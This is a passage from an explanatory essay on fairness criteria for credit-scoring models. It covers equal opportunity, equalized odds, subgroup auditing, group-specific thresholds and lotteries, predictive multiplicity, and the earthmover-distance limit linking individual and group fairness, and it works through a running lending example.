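The self-fulfilling prophecy is harder to rule out. A lender deliberately approves unqualified members of S so that their defaults will justify refusing S in future. Equal opportunity prevents a lender that wants good customers in T from approving only unqualified members of S, because if no good borrower in S gets a loan, no good borrower in T may get one either. But the lender can approve the required share of good borrowers in S and add as many defaulters as it likes. Under the rule in the table, 70% of the loans to S end in default, compared with 10% of the loans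 to T. With a cut-off of 0.8 for everyone, the default rate would be 10% in both groups.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a version without malice, in which a firm carelessly chooses members of S at random instead of looking for the qualified ones. If the lender approves a random half of S and the applicants in T who score 0.9, the true positive rate is 50% in both groups, while 55% of the loans to S go bad. Equalized odds blocks both versions, because the false positive rate is far higher in S than in T. But Räz points out that equalized odds can also be manipulated, and his reversal of scores within an interval showed that individual fairness does not fully protect against such abuse either.

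Equal opportunity permits subset targeting, just as statistical parity does. Parity between S and everyone else does not guarantee parity for smaller groups inside S, and Dwork and colleagues show how an advertiser could exploit this. The advertiser puts everyone with AIDS into one category, adds an equal share of the HIV-negative population, and refuses to do business with that category. HIV-positive people as a whole are placed in the category exactly as often as others, so parity holds, but the advertiser has shut out everyone with AIDS. A true positive rate is also an average over a group. If half of the good borrowers in S are women, the lender can approve the 63 men, refuse the 63 women and report a true positive rate of 50%.

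Equal opportunity also permits "reverse tokenism", a related trick in their catalogue. A bank accused of discriminating against S refuses one excellent applicant from outside S and cites the refusal as evidence that it is even-handed. Refusing one of T's good borrowers lowers T's true positive rate from 50% to just over 49%, and approving another good borrower from T restores it.

### Enforcing the criterion on many subgroups

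Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) set out to guard against subset targeting. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, they imagine a population divided evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier that gives the favourable outcome only to Black men and white women. Half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people receive it. If the label is unrelated to race and sex, the true positive rate is also 50% in each of these four groups. But it is 0% for Black women and white men, a pattern they call fairness gerrymandering.

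To remedy this, they enforce the group criterion on a very large collection of subgroups at once. The collection cannot include every possible subgroup, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore allow only subgroups defined by a fairly simple function of the protected attributes, such as "Black and female and over 60". This restriction also keeps rates measured on a large enough sample close to those in the population. The collection is still huge, since 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 full combinations.

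Kearns and colleagues work mainly with equal false positive rates, which they call equal opportunity. The difference in name is partly a matter of labels. Where a positive prediction is the unfavourable one, a false positive is someone who merited the better outcome. Their method applies equally to the true positive rate, TPR, and in the terms used here it requires

P(x is in g and Y = 1) × |TPR(g) − TPR| ≤ γ

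for every subgroup g in the collection. The first factor is the share of all applicants who belong to g and would repay, and the second is the gap between the subgroup's rate and the overall rate. With γ = 0.005, a subgroup whose good borrowers make up 10% of all applicants may have a rate up to 5 percentage points from the average. At 1% of applicants the permitted gap is 50 points, and below 0.5% there is no protection at all.

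Checking so many subgroups one by one would take too long, so Kearns and colleagues turn the audit into a prediction problem. The auditor takes only the people who merited the good outcome and tries to predict each one's decision from the protected attributes alone. The attributes carry no information about the decisions if all subgroups are treated alike. If some simple function of the attributes predicts the decisions, that function identifies a subgroup the classifier treats differently. In the example of race and sex, neither attribute helps predict the decisions by itself, but the two together predict every decision.

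Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and this kind of learning are equally hard. In the worst case, no efficient program can do either, even for subgroups as simple as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data despite such worst cases, and the result shows that they can also be used for auditing.

One way to build a fair classifier is to set up a game between two programs. In each round, the Auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation of the fairness constraint, and the Learner trains a new classifier with a penalty for the violations found so far. The final classifier is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. If both programs solved their tasks perfectly, it would approach the most accurate random mixture that meets the constraint.

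### What the experiments found

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on four datasets of 396 to 2,053 records. One covers 1,994 American communities, and the task was to predict which have high rates of violent crime. The protected attributes were 18 measures related to race. The most accurate classifier had an error rate of 12%. Its worst subgroup had an unfairness of 0.026, which means a gap of 26 percentage points in false positive rates if the subgroup contains a tenth of the population. Enforcing subgroup fairness reduced the unfairness to below 0.005, a gap of under 5 points for a subgroup of that size. It also raised the error rate to 16%, still below the roughly 30% from predicting low crime everywhere.

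They also trained classifiers with an existing method that equalises false positive rates for one protected attribute at a time. On three of the four datasets, these classifiers were much less fair to subgroups than those trained with the new method. The exception was a dataset of law students, where classifiers that were fair on single attributes were also nearly fair to subgroups. That dataset has few protected attributes, but this does not explain the result, because the gap was large on an income dataset with even fewer.

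*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites the result as a reason to audit combinations of attributes as well as single groups. It describes the finding as covering several families of fairness methods, but the 2018 experiments compared the new method with only one.

One limit of these figures is that Kearns and colleagues measured fairness on the same records they used for training. Another is that their auditor used a heuristic, so it could miss the worst subgroup, and the unfairness it found is only a lower bound. To test the auditor, they cut the crime data to two protected attributes and checked all of the roughly 400 subgroups. At the start, 61% of these had an unfairness above 0.02, and after 1,301 rounds none exceeded 0.0028. This is encouraging for two attributes, but an exhaustive check is infeasible for 18. On the income data, the game had not converged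 even after about 180,000 rounds.

### Why subgroups do not protect pairs

Kearns and colleagues present their criterion as a middle ground between group and individual fairness. They concede that the usual group criteria "promise essentially nothing about how an individual person will be treated". Enforcing a criterion on more groups strengthens the guarantee, but it still does not cover each pair of individuals.

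The subgroups depend only on protected attributes, so two people with the same protected attributes belong to the same subgroups. The exchange argument therefore still works, with smaller cells. If the two people also have the same label, exchanging their decisions changes no rate in any subgroup. In the running example, the only protected attribute is membership of S or T, so the rule in the table satisfies subgroup fairness with γ = 0, even though at 0.9 it refuses applicants from S and approves those from T.

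One could also define subgroups by score. The audit would then show that good borrowers in S who score 0.9 have a true positive rate of 0%. But the sensible cut-off of 0.8 would also fail the audit, because good borrowers who score 0.3 have a rate of 0% too. The criterion requires the same rate in every subgroup, however much the subgroups differ in credit risk, whereas individual fairness lets applicants' chances of approval differ by as much as the metric allows.

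Very small subgroups also remain unprotected, as they do under Rothblum and Yona's relaxed version of individual fairness. If the weighting were dropped and the subgroups shrunk to single people, every good borrower would need to have the same chance of a loan. A lender that cannot tell who will repay could guarantee this only by giving everyone the same chance. The perfect predictor would still pass, since the criterion never compares a person who would repay with one who would default.

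A variant that Kearns and colleagues attribute to Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum uses the similarity metric again. It requires that the average difference in treatment between people in different subgroups be at most proportional to the average distance between them. If S's applicants at 0.9 formed one subgroup and T's applicants at 0.9 another, the rule in the table would fail this test, because the average distance is 0 and the average difference in chances is 1. But because the test uses averages, it can miss a few badly treated pairs among many well-treated ones.

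## Group-specific thresholds and lotteries

The standard way to enforce equal opportunity gives each group its own threshold, so it too can treat people with equal scores differently. Hardt and colleagues proposed this method together with the criterion. It changes only how the lender turns scores into decisions, so researchers call it post-processing.

To decide on an applicant, the lender needs only their score and group. To set the rule in advance, it also needs to know what share of good and bad borrowers in each group scored above each level in the past. It does not have to retrain its model or look at anyone's features. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this approach, known as post-processing, as a standard tool for enforcing limits on error rates.

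### One threshold for each group

The method starts from the ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic), which shows every combination of error rates a score can produce. Each cut-off gives one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Lowering the cut-off moves the point up and to the right, from approving nobody to approving everyone. In the running example, the two groups have these curves:

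| Cut-off | S: false positive rate | S: true positive rate | T: false positive rate | T: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (approve nobody) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4.5% | 50% | 20.6% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 (approve everyone) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equal opportunity requires the two groups to be at the same height on their curves, but their horizontal positions can differ. The lender can therefore choose a target true positive rate, find the threshold that reaches it in each group, then repeat this for other targets and keep the most profitable one. If scores vary continuously, each group has a threshold for every target, so the lender needs no lottery.

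Suppose the lender keeps its cut-off of 0.5 in S and raises the cut-off in T to 0.8. Both true positive rates are now 50%. None of the 280 applicants in S scores between 0.5 and 0.8, so the decisions for the original 440 people are the same as with a common cut-off of 0.8. But a new applicant from S who scores 0.7 gets a loan, while a new applicant from T with the same score does not. If the score is still calibrated, both have a 70% chance of repaying. They are at distance 0 and their chances of approval differ by 1, which is the largest possible violation of individual fairness.

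The lender could avoid this by using a cut-off of 0.8 for everyone, but that would soon break equal opportunity. Suppose ten new applicants from S score 0.7, and seven of them would repay. With the common cut-off, the true positive rate in S falls to 63 in 133, or 47%, while it stays at 50% in T. If the lender instead approves the new applicants, on whom it expects to earn 25 each, the rate in S rises to 70 in 133, or 53%. To match this, it must give applicants in T who score 0.7 about a 5% chance of a loan, although applicants in S with the same score are certain to get one.

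### Two thresholds and a lottery

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because it also requires equal false positive rates, so both groups must be at the same point. Separate thresholds achieve this only where the two groups' ROC curves meet. In the running example, they meet only at the ends, where the lender approves nobody or everyone.

Hardt and colleagues solve this with a lottery. If the lender chooses at random between two thresholds for each applicant, its error rates lie on the straight line between those thresholds' points on the curve. It can therefore reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal, where decisions are no better than guesses. The best point that every group can reach lies on the lowest curve, which belongs to the group whose good borrowers the score identifies worst. For each of the other groups, the lender sets two thresholds. It refuses everyone below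 the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one, and gives everyone in between the same chance p of approval.

In the running example, T has the lower curve. The most profitable shared point has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 20.6%, which T reaches with a cut-off of 0.8 and no lottery. In S the same cut-off gives a false positive rate of 4.5%, so the lender must make its decisions in S less accurate. Because S has only two score values, the lender needs a lottery at each of them, and only one pair of lottery probabilities reaches the shared point.

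| Group | Score | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 82.4% |
| S | 0.3 | 17.6% |
| T | 0.9 | 100% |
| T | 0.7 | 0% |

Applicants who score 0.9 now have a worse chance in S than in T, and those who score 0.3 in S have a better chance than those who score 0.7 in T. The good borrowers in S gain nothing as a group, since their true positive rate was already 50%. On average, the lender turns away 11 good borrowers in S who score 0.9 and instead approves 11 who score 0.3, along with about 25 more people who default. With the same gains and losses as before, its expected earnings fall from 10,500 under equal opportunity to about 6,800.

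Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule that also looked at the applicants' features would do no better, provided that the score is the best possible prediction from those features. Given any rule that satisfies the criterion, the lender can decide each application by applying the rule to a random other person with the same score and group. That person is just as likely to repay, so neither the error rates nor the expected profit change, but the decision now depends only on the applicant's score and group. The same argument works for any oblivious criterion, so a lender that wants the most profit under equal opportunity never needs to know which applicants resemble each other in any other way.

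Lenders can find this method in Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, where it is the only post-processing technique. Fairlearn needs each person's protected attribute both to set the thresholds and to make predictions. The Alan Turing Institute warns in *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* that this information may be unavailable or that the law may not permit its use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act presents a clear difficulty because a separate threshold for each race uses race directly.

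### The cost in real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. For each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people), they used aggregate data on the number of people, the distribution of their scores, and the share at each score who did not default. For a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, they calculated the most profitable thresholds under each of five rules.

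| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, where 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, for equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | One per group, for equal approval rates | 69.8% |

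Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of the cost of parity. Equalized odds costs more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because the lender can no longer benefit from predicting repayment more accurately for white people than for others. The lender also lends more cautiously under equalized odds, so good borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan. Black people who would repay are at a disadvantage under the race-blind rule, but under parity they get loans more easily than other good borrowers.

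Only the race-blind rule guarantees the same decision to any two people with the same score. The maximum-profit rule treats people alike if they have the same estimated chance of repaying, which is a slightly different standard because the default rate at a given score varies between groups. Either rule could pass a test that requires equal treatment of people at distance 0, depending on whether the metric measures distance by score or by chance of repaying. The other three rules generally fail under both metrics. Most of the gap in treatment therefore comes from the fairness constraint rather than the pursuit of profit.

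The profit figures are for a simplified lender that either approves or refuses applicants and cannot charge riskier borrowers more. They also depend on the data's broad definition of default. The rules do not always rank in the same order by profit. In the running example, the lender can achieve parity by approving a quarter of each group, all with scores of 0.9, and expects to earn 8,250, which is more than it earns under equalized odds.

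Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when a lender can no longer improve its features or collect more data.

### Two scenarios with identical data

Whether a correction of this kind treats individuals fairly can depend on facts missing from the data. Hardt and colleagues prove this with the two imaginary situations, which they call Scenarios I and II, in which an accurate score either profiles people by group or measures only their wealth. In both, half the population belongs to group A = 1 and half to A = −1, and the label Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for those who do not.

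In Scenario I, people in group 1 repay with probability 88%, and people in group −1 with probability 12%. The lender also sees a record of past behaviour, such as financial activity for a loan or a driving record for insurance. The record equals Y plus normal noise with variance 1, so it depends on group only through Y. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone repays are e^(2(A + record)). The most accurate score is therefore A + record, which raises or lowers a person's score according to their group. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is the record alone.

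In Scenario II, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, with odds of e^(2 × wealth), and group 1 is richer. Wealth in each group is a mixture of two normal distributions, centred on A + 1 and A − 1 and weighted to give the same repayment rates as before. The most accurate score is now wealth alone. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is wealth − A, which subtracts one point from the wealth of each member of the richer group and adds one point to that of each member of the poorer group.

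The two scenarios produce the same statistics, so no test based on label, group and either score can distinguish them. In Scenario I, the most accurate score is A plus Y plus noise, so within each group it follows the same mixture of two normal distributions as wealth does in Scenario II. The odds of repaying at a given score are also the same, and in both scenarios subtracting A turns the most accurate score into the one that satisfies equalized odds.

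For individuals the scenarios are opposites. Take two people whose record (in Scenario I) or wealth (in Scenario II) is 0.5, one from each group:

| | Scenario I: record of 0.5 | Scenario II: wealth of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying, group 1 and group −1 | 95% and 27% | 73% and 73% |
| Most accurate score | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Equalized-odds score | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 |

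With a cut-off of 0 on the equalized-odds score, people with equal records get the same decision in Scenario I. In Scenario II, the person from group 1 is refused and the person from group −1 is approved, although they are equally wealthy and equally likely to repay. If similarity means having the same record or the same wealth, enforcing equalized odds restores individual fairness in Scenario I but violates it in Scenario II.

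Seeing the features does not settle which account of what causes repayment is correct, because a dataset containing group, record and wealth could fit both if wealth equals the record plus A. One pair of scenarios is enough to prove this limit on what statistics can establish, but it does not show how often real data are this ambiguous.

Hardt and colleagues accept that their correction in Scenario II is a form of affirmative action. They defend it, as they defend equal opportunity, by arguing that the lender should bear the burden of uncertainty. This defence is strongest if wealth is a crude predictor that the lender could replace. It is a weaker answer to the refused applicant from group 1, who is as good a risk as the person approved.

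### Smoothing the lottery

Even within a single group, the lottery for equalized odds creates sharp jumps in the chance of a loan. In Small and colleagues' analysis of the same 2003 data, which uses rescaled scores, a white applicant has no chance of a loan below a score of 25, a 50% chance from 25 up to 50, and a guaranteed loan from 50 upwards. Raising a score from 25 to 49.5 therefore brings an applicant no benefit, even though someone at 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default as someone at 49.5.

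Small and colleagues also object that Black applicants in the lottery have a 97.2% chance and white applicants a 50% chance, and no member of either group can get the other group's odds, whatever their score. They propose a criterion they call equalised individual odds, which requires that any chance given by some score in one group be available at some score in every other group. This is a weak requirement, because the two scores may be very different.

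Small and colleagues replace the flat lottery with a chance of approval that rises continuously from 0 at the lower threshold, t₀, to 1 at the upper threshold, t₁. In the simplest version, two straight lines meet at the score t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀), where the chance is p. This keeps the average chance between the thresholds at p, as in a flat lottery with the same thresholds and p. They then search again for values of t₀, t₁ and p that satisfy equalized odds. For white applicants, the chance is now about 19% at 24.5, 19.5% at 25 and 89% at 49.5.

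Smoothing barely changes accuracy. Across four types of curve, accuracy in the groups with lotteries changes by at most 0.016 percentage points from about 82%. The measured gap in error rates is 0.28 when each group has the threshold that maximises accuracy, and below 0.00014 with any of the curves. Smoothing also makes the Lipschitz constant, which here is the curve's steepest slope, finite. It is infinite for the flat lottery. For the smoothest curve it is 0.027 among white applicants, so a one-point difference in score changes the chance by at most 2.7 percentage points. For another curve it reaches 0.416 among Black applicants, so the same difference in score can change the chance by up to 42 percentage points. Small and colleagues guarantee only that the constant is finite.

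For Hispanic applicants it is infinite. Their ROC curve is the lowest at the chosen point, so the other groups are matched to it and Hispanic applicants keep a single threshold at 30. A Hispanic applicant with a score of 29.5 has no chance of a loan, and one with a score of 30 is certain to get it. The curves therefore smooth the decisions only for the other three groups. Hispanic applicants also never get intermediate odds, so the rule fails the criterion of equalised individual odds.

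The larger limit comes from what Small and colleagues count as similar. They assume that people of different groups are never similar, because a different group means a different set of thresholds. Their method therefore compares white applicants only with other white applicants. The thresholds they report give these chances of a loan to people with the same score:

| Group | Score 25, flat lottery | Score 25, straight lines | Score 40, flat lottery | Score 40, straight lines |
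|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 19% | 50% | 47% |
| Black | 97% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Hispanic | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Asian | 0% | 0% | 73% | 82% |

At a score of 25, the chance ranges from 0% to 84% even after smoothing. In these data, people with equal scores do not have exactly equal risk, so a metric based on risk would allow some difference. But a metric that treats people in different groups as dissimilar removes the comparison that individual fairness was meant to protect, between equally good applicants of different races. Methods that preserve similarity across groups have to give up something else.

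Small and colleagues also applied the curves to COMPAS, with four groups defined by race and sex. Under the flat lottery, white men with scores from 24 up to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. Smoothing again left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 67%. But it is doubtful whether courts should use any lottery. Jain and colleagues, who favour randomising many scarce goods, name criminal justice as a domain where it would be unjust.

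One moral argument for lotteries does not support group-specific odds either. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* uses Broome's account to argue that lotteries are sometimes fairer than thresholds. But under that account, people's odds follow the strength of their claims, whereas the lottery for equalized odds ignores score differences within a wide band and gives people with the same score different odds in different groups.

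### Who is affected can be a matter of chance

Thresholds are one of many ways to correct a model for group fairness. Other methods retrain the model under a constraint or alter the training data, and these often involve random choices that were not intended as a lottery. Two training runs can then produce models that are equally accurate and equally fair to groups but make different predictions for some people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

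Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, tested whether fairness corrections make predictions more arbitrary. They trained the same kind of model ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They applied several corrections to each model and measured how much the ten scores for each person varied. On a dataset of American high-school students, the uncorrected models mostly agreed. With one of the corrections, predictions were still consistent for about half the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin toss.

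The usual summary figures did not show this. On 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam, the corrections reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Two of the methods made scores more stable for half the people and much less stable for the other half. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of people, so group fairness need not make individual predictions arbitrary. Models with loose fairness constraints were about as arbitrary as those with strict ones.

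Adding a fairness constraint can leave more room for disagreement about individual decisions. Long and colleagues explain this with a single score and one threshold for everyone. Without the constraint, one threshold is the most accurate, but its average gap in error rates is 0.15. If the gap may be at most 0.1, that threshold is no longer allowed, and two others, one higher and one lower, tie for the best accuracy. The decision for anyone who scores between those two then depends on which one the developer happens to pick.

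They also prove that good group figures do not limit how much models can disagree about individuals. Twenty models can each be wrong about a different 5% of people and still be equally accurate in every group. For every person, one model's prediction then differs from the other nineteen. The construction is artificial, but it shows that accuracy and this form of group fairness alone cannot provide a general guarantee against such disagreement.

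Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of many corrected models to reduce the variation. With 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the student data, the variation fell to the level of the uncorrected models. The averaged model remained fair to groups in their experiments, though they could not prove that it always would.

Arbitrariness is a different fault from unequal treatment of similar people. If the choice of seed counts as part of the lottery, a student with a 50% chance has no complaint under the Lipschitz condition as long as similar students have about the same chance. Long and colleagues compared each person's scores across models, not the scores of similar people. Their results therefore bear more on the objection that a decision should not depend on luck than on the Lipschitz condition.

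The choice of method matters even more than the seed. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, tuned several correction methods to similar accuracy and group fairness on five datasets and recorded whose decisions each method changed. Of the people affected by at least one method, less than 9% were affected by all of them. One method can reach a fairness target by approving fewer men and another by approving more women, so methods with equal fairness figures can also approve very different numbers of people.

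Group-specific thresholds were fairly predictable in this comparison. When Krco and colleagues used them to enforce statistical parity on a dataset of American incomes, the thresholds changed 8.6% of decisions on average, and nearly all the same decisions changed in each of ten runs. One method that imposes the constraint during training changed 18.9% on average, but only 0.06% of people were affected in every run. A threshold rule can still be unfair to individuals, because it can refuse the same applicant from T in every run while approving an equal from S.

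The intended lotteries also affect groups unequally. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Fairness Interventions Are Arbitrary*, examined randomised corrections in standard toolkits and found that people in different groups can face different risks of an arbitrary decision. In the running example, a lender using equalized odds decides all 280 applications from S by lottery and none from T, because it needs randomness only where its predictions are too accurate to satisfy that criterion.

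Other work is more encouraging. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention* (2025) presents a method that also starts from each group's ROC curve. On COMPAS and census income data, it approximately satisfies statistical parity, equalized odds and a third group criterion at once, while changing few predictions. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) treats multiplicity, where many models are equally accurate, as an opportunity for a developer to search for one that is fairer to groups. It also derives the probability that a given person's prediction flips among such models, which a developer could use to find the people whose predictions depend most on which model is chosen.

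Even the group figures can mislead an organisation that corrects a model it does not control. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) applied six corrections to predictions of which students at an Ontario college would complete their programmes. They used 168,550 student records and their own model as a stand-in for a vendor's system. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two favoured already advantaged groups because their implementations used group size to identify which groups were disadvantaged.

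## Why individual fairness does not imply equal opportunity

Suppose the lender in the running example approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score, so an applicant with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of a loan. The difference between two applicants' chances then equals the distance between them, which is the difference between their scores. The rule therefore meets the Lipschitz condition for every pair of applicants, and applicants with equal scores have equal chances regardless of group.

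The rule still fails equal opportunity. Half of the good borrowers in S score 0.9 and half score 0.3, so their true positive rate is (0.9 + 0.3)/2, or 60%. In T, half score 0.9 and half score 0.7, which gives 80%.

As with the cut-off of 0.5, the gap arises because half of S's good borrowers have the same low score as many defaulters. Individual fairness requires equal chances for everyone with that score, so it does not remove the gap.

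Other individually fair rules produce the same 20-point gap. The most profitable one, which gives chances of 60%, 40% and 0% at scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, has true positive rates of 30% in S and 50% in T. The perverse rule that approves people with a probability of 1.2 minus their score has rates of 60% and 40%, so the gap favours S instead. No individually fair rule can produce a larger gap in this population. Applicants at 0.9 have the same chance in both groups and make up half of the good borrowers in each. The gap is therefore half the difference between the chances at 0.7 and 0.3, and the metric limits that difference to 40 points.

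### The earthmover distance

Dwork and colleagues proved a general version of this limit, which depends on how far apart two distributions of people are. They measure this with the earthmover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each distribution as a pile of earth, with more earth where there are more people. Moving some earth costs the amount moved multiplied by the distance it travels. The earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one pile into the other:

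d_EM(S, T) = the minimum of Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y) over all plans h.

Here h(x, y) is the share of the pile moved from x to y. The shares leaving x must add up to the share of S at x, and the shares arriving at y must add up to the share of T at y.

For the good borrowers in the running example, the plan with the smallest average distance leaves the half at 0.9 in place and moves the other half from 0.3 to 0.7. The average distance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Moving the half at 0.3 to 0.9 and the half at 0.9 to 0.7 doubles it to 0.4.

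### How much bias an individually fair rule can have

Dwork and colleagues define the bias between two distributions of people as the largest gap in average treatment that any rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition can produce. Their theorem, for total variation distance, is that

bias(S, T) ≤ d_EM(S, T),

with equality if no two people are more than 1 apart.

To prove the inequality, let p(x) be the approval chance of person x, and take any matching of people in S with people in T, splitting a person between several partners where necessary. Such a matching is called a coupling. The gap between the two groups' average approval chances is the average of p(x) − p(y) over the matched pairs (x, y). The Lipschitz condition limits p(x) − p(y) to d(x, y) for each pair, so the gap is at most the average distance between partners. This bound holds for every coupling, including the one with the smallest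 average distance, and that smallest average is the earthmover distance.

The proof that some rule reaches the limit uses duality. Finding the most biased rule is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. If chances could be any numbers from 0 upwards, the dual would be the problem of moving the earth with the least work. Capping chances at 1 makes no difference if no distance exceeds 1, because the lender can subtract the lowest chance from everyone's. This leaves the gap unchanged and makes the lowest chance 0, so the Lipschitz condition keeps all the others at or below 1.

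With larger distances, the limit can be far above the largest possible gap. Multiplying every distance in the example by 10 would raise the earthmover distance between the good borrowers to 2, but the gap could not exceed 0.5, because applicants at 0.9 would still have equal chances in both groups. For the limit to equal the largest possible gap, the distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from x to y is never more than the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to y, for any third person z. The coupling proof needs neither assumption.

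The upper limit extends to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as a choice among several sets of loan terms. It also holds under the relative distance, since any rule that meets that stricter test also passes under total variation. But the limit is not exact under the relative distance, and Dwork and colleagues left open the question of finding one that is. In the running example, the relative distance allows a chance of at most 59.9% at 0.7 if the chance at 0.3 is 40.1%. The largest possible gap in true positive rates is then 9.9 points, about half the gap the earthmover distance permits.

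*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarises the theorem by stating that individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the distance between the groups is small. The "only if" means that when the groups are far apart, some individually fair rule treats them very differently, though others may not. For example, giving everyone the same chance is individually fair and satisfies statistical parity however different the groups are.

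### Applying the theorem to people who would repay

The theorem is five years older than equal opportunity, and Dwork and colleagues used it to study statistical parity. But S and T in the theorem can be any two distributions of people. If S₁ and T₁ stand for the people in each group who would repay, the average approval chance in each is its true positive rate. It follows that every individually fair rule satisfies

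|TPR(S) − TPR(T)| ≤ d_EM(S₁, T₁).

The same step, applied to the people who would default, limits the gap in false positive rates. The three limits in the running example are as follows:

| People compared | Earthmover distance | S, approving by score | T, approving by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (statistical parity) | 0.34 | 45% | 79% |
| Would repay (equal opportunity) | 0.20 | 60% | 80% |
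| Would default (needed for equalized odds) | 0.41 | 33% | 74% |

Approving people with a probability equal to their score reaches all three limits at once. At every rank, T's scores are at least as high as S's, so the plan that moves people the shortest average distance only moves them upwards. That distance is therefore the difference between the average scores.

Two groups can be close together as a whole even when their members who merit the good outcome are far apart. The employer described earlier hires every finance student, and so hires half of each group, but only 20% of the talented students in S and 80% of those outside it. If the metric puts students of the same subject at distance 0 and students of different subjects at distance 1, the earthmover distance between the two groups is 0, so every individually fair rule satisfies statistical parity. But the distance between the talented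 students in the two groups is 0.6, and the employer's rule, which is individually fair, produces a gap of 0.6 in true positive rates. One can fairly blame the metric, which doesn't account for a subject meaning different things in the two groups. Still, the example shows that individual fairness and statistical parity together do not imply equal opportunity.

The good borrowers in two groups can also match exactly when the groups as a whole do not. This would happen if the groups differed only in the number of applicants with no chance of repaying.

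Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) describe a less artificial population in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*. It has a single feature, normally distributed with an average of 5 in one group and 4 in the other. The chance of the good outcome rises with the feature along the same S-shaped (logistic) curve in both groups, and 50% of the first group and 36% of the second merit the good outcome. They trained a model on this feature alone, and it failed equal opportunity at every cut-off except those that approve everyone or no one.

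A lottery that follows the curve is individually fair in this population if the distance between two people is a quarter of the difference in their features. It then meets the Lipschitz condition because the curve's slope never exceeds a quarter. With this distance, the groups are 0.25 apart, while the lottery's approval rates differ by 0.14. The theorem gives the largest possible difference over all fair rules, and a particular rule may produce a considerably smaller one.

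Statistical parity and equal opportunity both compare how often people receive the good outcome. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved a related limit for accuracy parity, which requires a model's average error to be the same in each group. If predictions change by at most ρ for each unit of distance between people, the gap in average error is at most

√(ρ² + 1) × W₁,

where W₁ is the earthmover distance between the groups' joint distributions of features and outcomes. The proof first shows that a person's error, the difference between prediction and outcome, cannot change quickly as features and outcome change together. The rest follows as in the theorem on bias.

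Zhao's limit is weak when base rates differ because its distance includes the outcome. In the running example, using the score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.36 in S and 0.315 in T, a gap of 0.045. Zhao's formula allows a gap of at least 0.67, because turning S into T requires changing a third of the outcomes from default to repayment. The limit for equal opportunity compares only people who would repay, so a difference in base rates does not by itself increase it.

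### An advertiser who drives a minority away

A hostile firm can exploit the distance between groups. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority S makes up 10% of the population and everyone else is in T. The metric divides people into two clusters, roughly by credit score. People within a cluster are very close together, and people in different clusters are very far apart. The low-score cluster contains 90% of S and an equal number of people from T. In a population of 1,000, the clusters look like this:

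| | Low-score cluster | High-score cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| T | 90 | 810 | 900 |

A lender shows people in the high-score cluster an advertisement for a loan on good terms and people in the other cluster one on worse terms. This seems reasonable because people who are better able to repay get the better offer. A lender that wants to avoid S can replace the second advertisement with a hostile message designed to repel customers, which loses it 90% of S and only 10% of T.

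The hostile lender satisfies the Lipschitz condition because it treats everyone within a cluster alike. If the clusters are at distance 1 and people within each are at distance 0, the earthmover distance between S and T is 0.8, which equals the gap the lender creates between the two groups. The lender treats the 90 members of T in the low-score cluster as badly as the members of S in that cluster. It accepts losing these 90 customers, who are a small part of its business, to get rid of the minority.

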